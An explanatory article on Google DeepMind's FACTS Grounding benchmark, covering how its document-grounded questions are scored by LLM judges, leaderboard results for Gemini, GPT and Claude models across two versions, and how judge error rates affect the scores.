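# FACTS Grounding: Google DeepMind's test of whether AI answers stay faithful to a supplied document

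## What FACTS Grounding tests and how its score is calculated

FACTS Grounding is a benchmark for large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Every question comes with a document, and the model must answer using only that document. Other language models then grade the answer. Google DeepMind and Google Research launched the test on 17 December 2024, with a public leaderboard on Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions and AI benchmarks. Each model on the leaderboard gets a single factuality score, given as a percentage.

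Language models sometimes produce fluent but unsupported statements, which researchers call hallucinations. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on the test, distinguishes two situations. In the first, a model is given a text and should stick to it, as when it summarises a report. In the second, it answers from memory or outside sources, and its claims are judged against facts about the world. FACTS Grounding covers only the first situation. An answer is grounded if the prompt and its document support every claim that needs support.

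A grounded answer can be false. If the document gives a wrong date, a grounded answer repeats that date. An answer that corrects the date from the model's own knowledge fails because it is ungrounded, even though it is true. Jacovi and colleagues state explicitly that a model must leave out outside knowledge even where it conflicts with the document.

This makes "factuality score" an awkward name. *HalluLens* (2025), another hallucination benchmark, uses "factuality" only for agreement with established world knowledge. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "faithfulness hallucination" for text that conflicts with the prompt or goes beyond it, and "factuality hallucination" for text that conflicts with what is known about the world. By either definition, FACTS Grounding does not measure factuality. A high score means a model stays close to its source, which is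 useful when the source is good.

Long answers are hard to grade because they have no single correct wording. A grader can't compare a five-paragraph summary with a stored answer, as it could if the question asked for a year, so it has to check each claim against the document. According to Jacovi and colleagues, specialised fact-checking classifiers struggle with this because they handle only short texts or cannot do the reasoning involved. Google therefore prompts general-purpose language models to act as judges.

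Such judges also have trouble with long texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared model judges with human experts on outputs averaging more than 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a rubric, GPT-5.2 matched the experts on 71% of comparisons between Chinese research reports, but on only 20% when ranking scientific surveys by content. These percentages don't apply directly to FACTS Grounding, because its answers are typically much shorter and the experts were rating overall quality. The large difference between the two results is still a reason to look closely at how the judges work.

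### The questions

The benchmark has 1,719 examples, 860 public and 859 private. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding 1.0 Public Examples*, which describes the public set, lists three parts to each example: a system instruction, a user request and a context document. The system instruction tells the model to use only the document. Some instructions also specify the answer's format; one requires headed sections with exactly three bullet points in each.

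Human raters from outside Google wrote the prompts based on documents from the web. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *FACTS Grounding* (2024), gives the mix of subjects as 29.0% medical, 22.3% legal, 19.2% internet and technology, 18.1% financial and 11.4% retail. The most common tasks are finding facts (31.6%) and finding and summarising material (29.7%). The rest include explaining terms, comparing concepts, listing pros and cons, and writing summaries in various formats.

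Documents run up to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words, but most are not very long. The average is 2,500 tokens, or about 1,600 words.

Google told the raters to avoid requests that needed creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning, and questions about an author's tone or intent. Its researchers then checked every example by hand and discarded those that broke these rules, along with scanned PDFs whose text had come out unreadable. These exclusions were meant to test grounding separately from other skills. As a result, the score is little evidence of how well a model handles work such as legal or financial analysis, where the useful part of an answer is often an inference that the document supports but doesn't state.

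One public example uses a medical study of about 2,100 tokens, in which researchers at Foch Hospital in France compared pregnancy outcomes in women aged 40 and over with those in women aged 25 to 35. The system instruction limits the model to the passage, and the user asks for a summary of the outcomes across the study's three kinds of complications (obstetric, fetal and neonatal). A good answer reports the findings for each kind. If a model also says, correctly, that the chance of Down's syndrome rises with the mother's age, but the passage doesn't mention this, the claim is ungrounded and the whole answer fails.

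### Contamination and the private half

The documents come from the web, so models may have seen them in training, a problem known as contamination. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge this and make three arguments in response. First, the requests and instructions were newly written, and answering a new request about a document the model has already seen is an ordinary use of a language model. Second, pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, does not optimise for the skill being tested, which is answering only from the document. Third, all the leading models have trained on large amounts of web text, so none has a special advantage.

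The point about new requests held at launch, but it is weaker now because the 860 public requests have been online ever since, and any developer could train on them, deliberately or not. The argument that models are equally exposed supports their ranking more than the level of their scores, since contamination could raise every model's score.

The private half is the stronger safeguard because nobody can train a model on questions they have never seen. Kaggle has held the private questions and run the tests since December 2025, under the arrangement described in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). The published score is the average of the public and private halves, so the public questions still account for half of it.

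### From verdicts to a percentage

Version 1, the launch version of the test, used three AI models as judges: Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google used several in case a judge favoured answers from its own model family. Each judge receives the request, the document and the answer, and returns a single verdict of grounded or not grounded.

The judges Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o are prompted to label each sentence of an answer as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing support. For a supported or contradictory sentence, they must also quote the passage that shows it. The prompt includes an example in which the document says only that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. "Bananas are green" is contradictory. "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, because the document doesn't mention prices. "Enjoy your fruit!"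 needs no support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a simpler prompt, under which it labels each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the answer fails if any sentence is inaccurate. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompt templates and kept, for each judge, the one that best matched human labels.

The unadjusted score is the percentage of answers that a judge accepts, averaged over the judges. A model could easily raise this score by giving vague answers, since they contain almost no ungrounded claims. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and gets a fully grounded but useless reply: "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue."

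An eligibility check deals with such answers. The same three models compare each answer with a baseline answer and judge whether it has no issues, minor issues or major issues in following the user's instructions. Only major issues count against an answer, and in version 1 it is ineligible only if all three judges find them. The judges don't see the document, because they matched human labels better when given the user's request without it. Jacovi and colleagues wanted the score to mainly measure grounding and the check to remove only the worst answers.

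An ineligible answer counts as inaccurate, whatever the grounding verdicts were. Google DeepMind describes the eligibility check as coming before the grounding check, but the order makes no difference to the result. For one judge and one half of the questions, the calculation is:

score = 100 × (answers that the judge finds grounded and that are eligible) ÷ (all answers)

Three judges and two halves give six such scores, and the factuality score is their plain average. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, which led the leaderboard at launch, had these:

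| Judge | Public half | Private half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8 | 86.3 |

The six numbers average 83.57, which rounds to the published 83.6% (95% confidence interval ±1.8 points). The unadjusted score was 85.6%, so the eligibility check lowered this model's score by two points. Jacovi and colleagues report that the reduction is usually 1% to 5%. Across the nine models whose averages they publish, it ranges from 0.4 points (OpenAI's o1-preview) to 2.9 (Gemini 1.5 Flash).

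The score averages the judges' grounding verdicts instead of taking a majority vote, so an eligible answer that two judges accept and one rejects earns two thirds of a point. A score of 83.6% is therefore an average across the judges, not the share of answers that passed. About 77% passed by GPT-4o's verdicts and about 88% by Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Google DeepMind lists "potentially noisy" judges among the benchmark's limitations and offers the averaging as a partial remedy.

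### One ungrounded claim fails the answer

One ungrounded claim in an answer lowers the score as much as ten would, which makes the percentage easy to misread. Suppose that each claim has a 97% chance of being grounded, independently of the others. An answer with 10 claims would then have about a 74% chance of passing (0.97^10), and an answer with 20 claims about a 54% chance, even though each claim is just as likely to be grounded in both.

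Ten claims is a realistic number for one answer. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) breaks 500 answers into separate claims and finds an average of 9.9 per answer.

In the made-up case, a score of 74% therefore means that 26% of answers fail, although only 3% of claims are ungrounded. Some of those claims may be true, since a true statement from outside the document also fails. In a real score, some of the 26% would also be ineligible answers and mistakes by the judges. By the same calculation, if the 83.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental came entirely from 10-claim answers with independent errors, about 98% of its claims would be grounded.

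There is some evidence on whether the independence assumption holds. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies from memory and checked each fact against Wikipedia and Google Search. A fact was slightly more likely to be false if the one before it was false (a correlation of around 0.1), but there was no link between facts further apart. The assumption therefore looks roughly right within an answer, at least for that task, but it is less reliable across answers. If most of the errors come from a few difficult documents, more answers pass for the same overall error rate. In the extreme case, where the 3% of claims that are bad are all in 3% of the answers, 97% of answers pass.

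Zhao and colleagues also found that the share of correct facts fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a longer answer would then be more likely to fail both because it makes more claims and because each claim is more likely to be wrong. They attribute the drop to the model running out of facts it has learned well, which may not apply when a document supplies the facts. But making more claims still increases the chance of an error, so the rule favors short answers. The eligibility check offsets this only for answers so thin that all the judges reject them.

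*MedRiskEval* (2025), a separate study of language models in health care, uses 219 of the medical examples without the all-or-nothing rule. It reports the proportion of sentences that are supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support. These proportions come closer to showing how much of a text a reader can rely on, while the all-or-nothing score suits a reader who wants to know how often an answer needs no correction.

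### What version 2 changed

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 2 in December 2025. Version 2 uses the same questions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, so the judges no longer include an Anthropic model. Cheng and colleagues also "slightly modified" the grounding prompt and tested combinations of judge and prompt on 320 examples with human ratings.

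The calculation otherwise works as before, but averages over two judges. The same two models check eligibility, though Cheng and colleagues do not state whether both must still agree to disqualify an answer. If so, disqualification now takes two objections instead of three.

Version 2 is one of four parts of the FACTS Benchmark Suite. The other three test factual recall from memory, web search, and answering questions about images. The suite's overall result, the FACTS Score, is the average of all four parts, so it differs from the grounding score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, has 62.1 overall and 74.2 for grounding.

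New judges can change a model's score even if its answers stay the same, so percentages from the two versions are not directly comparable. Developers' reports can make it hard to tell which version was used. *Thomson* (2026), a model report from August, still describes the FACTS Grounding score as an aggregate over three judges, as in version 1.

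## Leaderboard scores for Gemini, GPT and Claude models since December 2024

Google's models ranked first when version 1 launched in December 2024, and again in mid-2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8%. It also led the first version 2 results in December 2025, but scored only 74.2% because the new judges are stricter. By March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had overtaken it.

### Version 1 scores

The December 2024 scores below are the launch results from Jacovi and colleagues. The later ones come from Google's reports on its own models. The March scores are from the Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of small open models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) gives two June scores for the same model, with "thinking" off and on. A thinking model, also called a reasoning model, works through intermediate steps before it answers. The July scores,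 including the 87.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, are from the Gemini Team's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

| Model | Score (%) | 95% interval | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 | not given | July 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, thinking on | 86.8 | not given | June 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3 | not given | July 2025 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.6 | not given | March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, thinking off | 84.1 | not given | June 2025 |
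| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 83.6 | ±1.8 | December 2024 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82.9 | ±1.8 | December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 82.8 | not given | March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 82.4 | not given | July 2025 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 release) | 82.4 | not given | July 2025 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.0 | ±1.9 | December 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.4 | ±1.9 | December 2024 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.1 | not given | July 2025 |
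| GPT-4o | 78.8 | ±1.9 | December 2024 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 77.7 | not given | July 2025 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 74.8 | not given | July 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 74.2 | ±2.1 | December 2024 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.0 | ±2.1 | December 2024 |
| o3 | 69.9 | not given | July 2025 |
| o4-mini | 62.1 | not given | July 2025 |
| o1-mini | 62.0 | ±2.3 | December 2024 |
| o1-preview | 61.7 | ±2.3 | December 2024 |

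Google took the June and July figures from the Kaggle leaderboard, including those for its competitors' models. The July report repeats the launch scores of Gemini 1.5 Flash and 1.5 Pro, so the older and newer figures seem to be on the same scale.

The later scores have no confidence intervals, but they should also be accurate to about ±2 points because they are based on the same number of questions. A gap of less than about three points between two models may therefore be chance. The best score rose by more than that in about seven months, from 83.6% to 87.8%, so the share of failed answers fell by about a quarter, from 16.4% to 12.2%.

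### Version 2 scores

Google DeepMind (2025) listed 15 models when it announced version 2 on 9 December. The table gives the grounding scores that Cheng and colleagues report for them, plus a later score for GPT-5.2 from The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark results.

| Model | Score (%) | 95% interval | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.2 | not given | March 2026 |
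| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | ±2.0 | December 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | ±2.1 | December 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | ±2.1 | December 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | ±2.1 | December 2025 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | ±3.3 | December 2025 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 61.8 | ±2.3 | December 2025 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | ±2.3 | December 2025 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 | ±2.3 | December 2025 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 | ±2.4 | December 2025 |
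| Grok 4 | 54.7 | ±2.3 | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | ±2.3 | December 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | ±2.3 | December 2025 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 | ±2.3 | December 2025 |
| o3 | 36.2 | ±2.2 | December 2025 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | ±3.0 | December 2025 |

Claude 4.5 Opus and o4-mini have wider intervals than the other models. The intervals are about as wide as 860 questions would give, so these two scores may cover only half of the test's 1,719 questions.

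The GPT-5.2 score of 76.2% is second-hand and somewhat uncertain. The newsletter of 25 March describes the FACTS suite as new, more than three months after its launch. It also ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first in the overall suite with 67.71%, although Cheng and colleagues had already reported 68.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. Either the newsletter's list was incomplete or Kaggle had removed or rescored Gemini 3 Pro. Even if the GPT-5.2 score is right, its two-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance.

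Google DeepMind (2024) promised at launch to maintain and update the leaderboard. Kaggle was evidently still adding models in early 2026, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were not among the 15 models of December 2025. It is unclear whether Kaggle has added more since March, or whether Google's newer model cards report scores on the test. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index runs to November 2026 and includes Gemini 4 Argon, but it gives only names and dates. At least one developer was still using the test in August 2026, when the model report *Thomson* described the model's score.

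### Why Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.8% to 74.2%

The questions did not change, so the fall must come from the judging or from a change in the model's answers. There is good evidence that the judging caused it.

Cheng and colleagues tried the old and new judges on the same 320 answers. Their figures imply that with the version 1 prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 96% of the answers, GPT-4o 85% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77%, an average of 86%. With the version 2 prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 77% and GPT-5 64%, an average of 70%. The score for the same answers therefore fell by about 16 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 13.6 points.

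Four other models have scores under both versions. The next table shows the failure rate for each of the five, which is 100 minus its factuality score.

| Model | Failed in version 1 (%) | Failed in version 2 (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.2 | 25.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.7 | 30.1 | 2.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.9 | 43.9 | 2.1 |
| o3 | 30.1 | 63.8 | 2.1 |
| o4-mini | 37.9 | 70.7 | 1.9 |

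The failure rate roughly doubled for all five models and for the 320 fixed answers, where it rose from 14% to 30%. It is unlikely that models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all became worse by the same factor. A small part of a model's drop in score could still have another cause, such as different settings when Kaggle reran the test.

The doubling also explains why o3 seems to have been affected so much more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 lost 33.7 points because it was already failing more often. The order of the five models did not change.

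Five models are too few for a conversion formula, but the ratio gives a rough idea of progress between the versions. If it also holds for GPT-5.2, its 76.2% in version 2 would be about 89% in version 1, only about one point above Gemini 2.5 Pro's score as of July 2025.

### Model size

Developers don't publish the sizes of most of these models, but they sell them in tiers that roughly indicate relative size. The higher-tier model often scores clearly higher. In version 1, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 7.8 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3.5 Haiku by 5.2. In version 2, GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini by 11.3 points and Grok 4 beat Grok 4 Fast by 11.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash in both versions.

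In several cases, all in version 1, a company's smaller model outscored its larger one. Gemini 1.5 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro by 2.9 points, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 2.0 Pro by 1.8, and Claude 4 Sonnet beat Claude 4 Opus by 1.4. Any one of these gaps could be due to chance. The eligibility check doesn't explain the Gemini 1.5 gap, because Flash also led by 3.1 points on the unadjusted score. Still, these results rule out a large and reliable advantage for a company's biggest model.

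Google's Gemma models allow a better test because their sizes are public. Size here means the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the Gemma 3 models scored as follows:

- 1 billion parameters: 36.4%
- 4 billion: 70.1%
- 12 billion: 75.8%
- 27 billion: 74.9%

Almost all of the gain among the Gemma 3 models comes between the two smallest, with none between the two largest. The older Gemma 2 family has a similar pattern, scoring 43.8% at 2 billion parameters, 62.0% at 9 billion and 62.4% at 27 billion. The larger Gemma 3 models also trained on more text, so size alone does not explain the gains.

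Gemma 3 kept improving on other tests between 12 and 27 billion parameters. Its score rose from 60.6% to 67.5% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and from 6.3% to 10.0% on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts. One plausible explanation is that a model needs a certain level of skill to follow a document at all, and that beyond this level extra size mostly adds knowledge, which FACTS Grounding does not measure.

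How a model is trained seems to matter more than its size. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters beat Gemma 2 with 27 billion by 7.7 points. The Gemma Team changed many things between the two families, so the gain has no single documented cause. Gemma 3's training included data that encourages models to attribute statements to the supplied text, to hedge and to refuse, and the team reports that such data improves results on factuality tests. But it gives no separate figure for FACTS Grounding and doesn't present the data as new in Gemma 3, so the data may not explain the gain.

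### Newer models against older ones

In version 1, each new generation of Gemini scored higher than the last. The Pro models rose from 80.0% (Gemini 1.5) to 82.8% (2.0) and 87.8% (2.5), and the Flash models from 82.9% to 84.6% and 85.3% over the same generations. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet (79.1%) did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (79.4%).

The pattern reverses in version 2, where Claude 4.5 Opus beat Claude 4.1 Opus by 7.3 points, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 5.2 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini drop is too large to be chance. Gemini 3 Pro improved on its predecessor in other parts of the FACTS suite, gaining 13 points on recall from memory and 20 points on web search. Perhaps a model that can recall more facts is also more likely to add facts that aren't in the document, which lowers its score on this test. Cheng and colleagues don't examine this possibility.

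GPT-5.1's result is more puzzling. It scored 50.0%, nearly 20 points below GPT-5, and then GPT-5.2 scored 76.2%. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have lost that much ability in one release and regained it in the next. GPT-5.1 also did worse than GPT-5 on the suite's other three tests, so its problem was not specific to documents. Kaggle may have run GPT-5.1 with less reasoning, which would fit its 3.3 searches per question in the search test, against 4.3 for GPT-5. This is a guess, because Cheng and colleagues don't report the settings.

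### The low scores of o1, o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI's o-series reasoning models have done badly in both versions. At launch, o1-preview and o1-mini came last, about 17 points below GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model without this kind of reasoning. By mid-2025, o3 had reached 69.9%, still below GPT-4o mini. In version 2, o3 and o4-mini took the last two places, behind GPT-4.1, another non-reasoning model.

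Almost all of o1-preview's and o1-mini's failures at launch were answers that the judges considered ungrounded. Disqualifying ineligible answers lowered their already low scores by only 0.4 and 0.5 points, respectively. Cheng and colleagues give no unadjusted scores for version 2, so the effect of disqualification on o3's 36.2% can't be calculated. But o3's failure rate rose by the same factor as the Gemini models' did, which suggests that the change to version 2 didn't affect it unusually.

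Reasoning in general doesn't explain the low scores of o3 and o4-mini either. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 84.1% with thinking off and 86.8% with it on, so thinking may have helped and didn't cause a large drop. DeepSeek R1, also a reasoning model, scored 82.4%. GPT-5 reasons too and scored 69.6% in version 2, almost twice o3's score, though it is also one of the two judges. Too little reasoning is unlikely to explain the low scores, at least in version 1, since *Gemini 2.5* lists both o3 and o4-mini under their "high" setting.

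The remaining possible explanation is how these models write their answers. They might add facts from memory where other models would stop, but there is no direct evidence of this. The suite's memory test offers a weak check, because it records how often a model declines to answer. The rate was only 1.9% for o3, against 13.3% for GPT-5, which fits this explanation. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro also declined only 1.9% of the time, and it had the best grounding score of the 15 models.

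The o-series models might also write longer answers, which would give them more chances to fail under the all-or-nothing rule. If each claim were equally reliable and errors were independent, o3's answers would need to contain about 2.8 times as many claims as Gemini 2.5 Pro's for length alone to explain the gap between them in version 1, and 3.4 times as many in version 2. Differences that large would be easy to see in the answers, but neither Jacovi and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues report answer lengths.

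## How well the judges agree with human raters

All of these scores depend on the judges' verdicts. A judge's false-pass rate is the share of ungrounded answers it accepts, and its false-fail rate is the share of grounded answers it rejects. Google compared the judges with human labels once for each version of the test. In both studies, the chosen judges accepted between 32% and 56% of the answers people had labelled ungrounded.

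### The version 1 study

Jacovi and colleagues chose among seven prompt templates by running each judge on a private set of answers with human labels. Some templates ask for one verdict on the whole answer. Others ask about each sentence, and one of these adds a second check of every sentence label. GPT-4o accepted 98% of ungrounded answers with the most lenient template and 18% with the strictest, but with the strictest it also rejected 39% of grounded answers.

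They chose each judge's template by macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision and recall. For grounded answers, precision is the share of accepted answers that really are grounded, and recall is the share of grounded answers that the judge accepts. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded answers. The chosen combinations did as follows:

| Judge | False-pass rate (%) | False-fail rate (%) | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 |
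|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.2 | 11.3 | 83.5 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.5 | 5.2 | 86.9 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 17.2 | 80.5 | 69.7 |

Jacovi and colleagues report that the set has 402 answers, 87% of them grounded, but their error rates fit a set of 406, with 344 grounded and 62 ungrounded. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro's false-pass rate of 56.45% is 35 out of 62. This discrepancy hardly matters, but with so few ungrounded answers, each false-pass rate has a margin of error of about 12 points.

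Accuracy would have been a poor way to choose a template because most of the answers are grounded. A judge that called every answer grounded would be right 85% of the time, more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but its macro-F1 would be only 46 because its F1 score on ungrounded answers would be zero.

Macro-F1 has a weakness too, which Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy*. F1 scores depend on the mix of classes in the test set. They recommend choosing judges by Youden's J, which is 100% minus the two error rates. J is 0% for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the human labels and 100% for a perfect one. Choosing by J would have changed the template for two of the three judges. With a template that asked about each sentence separately, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a false-pass rate of 21% and a false-fail rate of 22%. It would have caught far more ungrounded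 answers than with the template Google used.

### The version 2 study

For the new set of 320 labelled answers, Cheng and colleagues report each judge's accuracy, precision and recall but not its two error rates, which have to be worked out. Take Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had an accuracy of 75.94% (243 of 320), a recall of 83.33% and a precision of 85.71%. If G is the number of grounded answers:

- It correctly accepted 0.8333G answers and wrongly rejected 0.1667G.
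- It accepted 0.8333G ÷ 0.8571 = 0.9722G answers in total, so it wrongly accepted 0.1389G.
- Its errors add up to 0.3056G, which must equal 320 − 243 = 77. G is therefore 252.

Of the answers, 252 were grounded and 68 were ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly accepted 35 of the ungrounded answers and wrongly rejected 42 of the grounded ones. GPT-5's figures also give 252 grounded answers, of which it wrongly rejected 69, and it wrongly accepted 22 ungrounded ones. Cheng and colleagues give the ratio of grounded to ungrounded answers as 79:19, presumably a misprint for 79:21.

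The same method gives error rates for all five old and new judges on these answers:

| Judge | Prompt | False-pass rate (%) | False-fail rate (%) | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | version 2 | 51.5 | 16.7 | 75.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | version 2 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 71.6 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o | version 1 | 70.6 | 11.5 | 75.9 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | version 1 | 85.3 | 1.2 | 80.9 | 56.9 |
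| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | version 1 | 72.1 | 21.4 | 67.8 | 53.2 |

A judge that always answered "grounded" would be right 79% of the time on this set, more often than either of the new judges, but its macro-F1 would be 44, compared with their 65.

### Are the new judges "significantly improved"?

Cheng and colleagues describe the version 2 judges as "significantly improved", and the table mostly supports that description. Average macro-F1 rose from 57 to 65. The average false-pass rate fell from 76% to 42%, while the average false-fail rate doubled from 11% to 22%. Youden's J, which combines both error rates, rose from 13% to 36%. The new judges are clearly better at telling grounded answers from ungrounded ones, but they are still far from reliable.

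Much of the gain comes from the prompt. With the version 1 prompt, GPT-5 had a false-pass rate of 72% and a J of 21%, hardly better than GPT-4o's 18%. The version 2 prompt raised GPT-5's J to 40%. It suits the two models that Cheng and colleagues chose, but it isn't better in general, since it lowered macro-F1 for three of the five models they tried with both prompts.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because Google DeepMind chose the winners from 13 combinations of model and prompt using the same 320 answers that it then cites as evidence of their quality. Some of the winners' lead is probably luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old prompt came within half a point on macro-F1, a gap that a few different verdicts could close. Testing on new labelled answers would show how large the improvement is, but Google DeepMind doesn't report such a test.

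The old judges also did much worse on the new set than on the original one. With the same prompts, their average false-pass rate rose from 45% in the version 1 study to 76% here. Perhaps the newer set contains subtler errors, or its raters were stricter. Either way, a judge's error rates vary with the answers it grades, which complicates any attempt to correct the scores.

### Correcting the scores for the judges' errors

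If p is the true share of grounded answers, a judge with known error rates should produce this score on average:

observed score = p × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − p) × (false-pass rate)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this equation for p:

p = (observed score − false-pass rate) ÷ (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

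Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for tests such as medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language model judges.

On average, the version 2 judges pass 41.9% of ungrounded answers and fail 22.0% of grounded ones. At these rates, a model would score about 78 if all its answers were grounded and about 42 if none were. Scores would therefore span only 36 points, so a one-point gap on the leaderboard corresponds to a gap of nearly three percentage points in the share of grounded answers.

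Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 74.2 would then mean that about 90% of its answers are grounded. That figure is imprecise because the judges' error rates are estimated from only 320 labels. Applying the confidence interval proposed by Lee and colleagues to the two judges' average error rates gives a range of about 75% to 100%.

Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. With the version 2 rates, it overrates models whose true share of faithful answers is below about 66% and underrates those above it.

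The correction fails for o3. The model's score of 36.2 is below the 42 that a wholly ungrounded model should get, so p comes out negative. Sampling error alone can't explain this, because even if the true false-pass rate were only 30%, just 13% of o3's answers would be grounded. That is hard to believe of a model that scored 69.9 in version 1.

Comparing the two versions is a further check. The questions are the same, so a model's corrected share should be about the same in both. The next table applies each version's average error rates, taken from its own validation study, to the five models with scores in both:

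| Model | Corrected share, version 1 (%) | Corrected share, version 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 78 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 78 | 39 |
| o3 | 57 | −16 |
| o4-mini | 40 | −35 |

The two columns roughly agree for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the gap between them grows as the models get weaker. Disqualification, which the formula leaves out, could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. If 57% of o3's answers were grounded, its unadjusted score in version 2 should be about 63. Disqualification would have to remove 26 points to bring that down to 36.2, and at launch it never removed more than three.

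The judges' error rates more likely differ between answering models, because of the all-or-nothing rule. An answer with five ungrounded claims is easier to catch than an answer with one, so the false-pass rate should be lower for a model that makes many errors. Each extra claim also gives a judge another chance to reject a grounded answer by mistake. If GPT-5 wrongly rejects 27% of grounded answers with 10 claims, and its mistakes on each claim are independent, it would wrongly reject 47% of those with 20. Both effects would lower a weak or wordy model's score below what the formula predicts.

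Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind on a different task. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. For one judge, Mistral Large, J was 9% on Gemma's answers and 38% on Qwen's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind.

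Fiedler therefore recommends measuring a judge's error rates separately for each answering model before comparing models. Cheng and colleagues publish only pooled figures, and they don't name the models that wrote the 320 answers. Correcting every model's score with the same pair of error rates can't change the order of the leaderboard, so it can't reveal a wrong ranking. The corrected shares are useful for showing how much the judges' errors could matter, but not for estimating how often each model's answers are grounded.

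### The eligibility check misses most bad answers

Jacovi and colleagues validated the eligibility check on a separate set of 450 labelled answers. With the chosen prompt, the three judges had these results:

| Judge | False-positive rate (%) | False-negative rate (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.3 | 62.7 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.3 | 74.0 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 80.7 | 69.6 |

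The rates fit 150 "positive" and 300 "negative" answers, but Jacovi and colleagues don't define "positive". It almost certainly means ineligible. If it meant eligible, each judge would be rejecting 63% to 81% of eligible answers, and all three would have to agree in rejecting at least 17% of them. Disqualification would then have lowered the models' scores by far more than the 0.4 to 2.9 points it did at launch.

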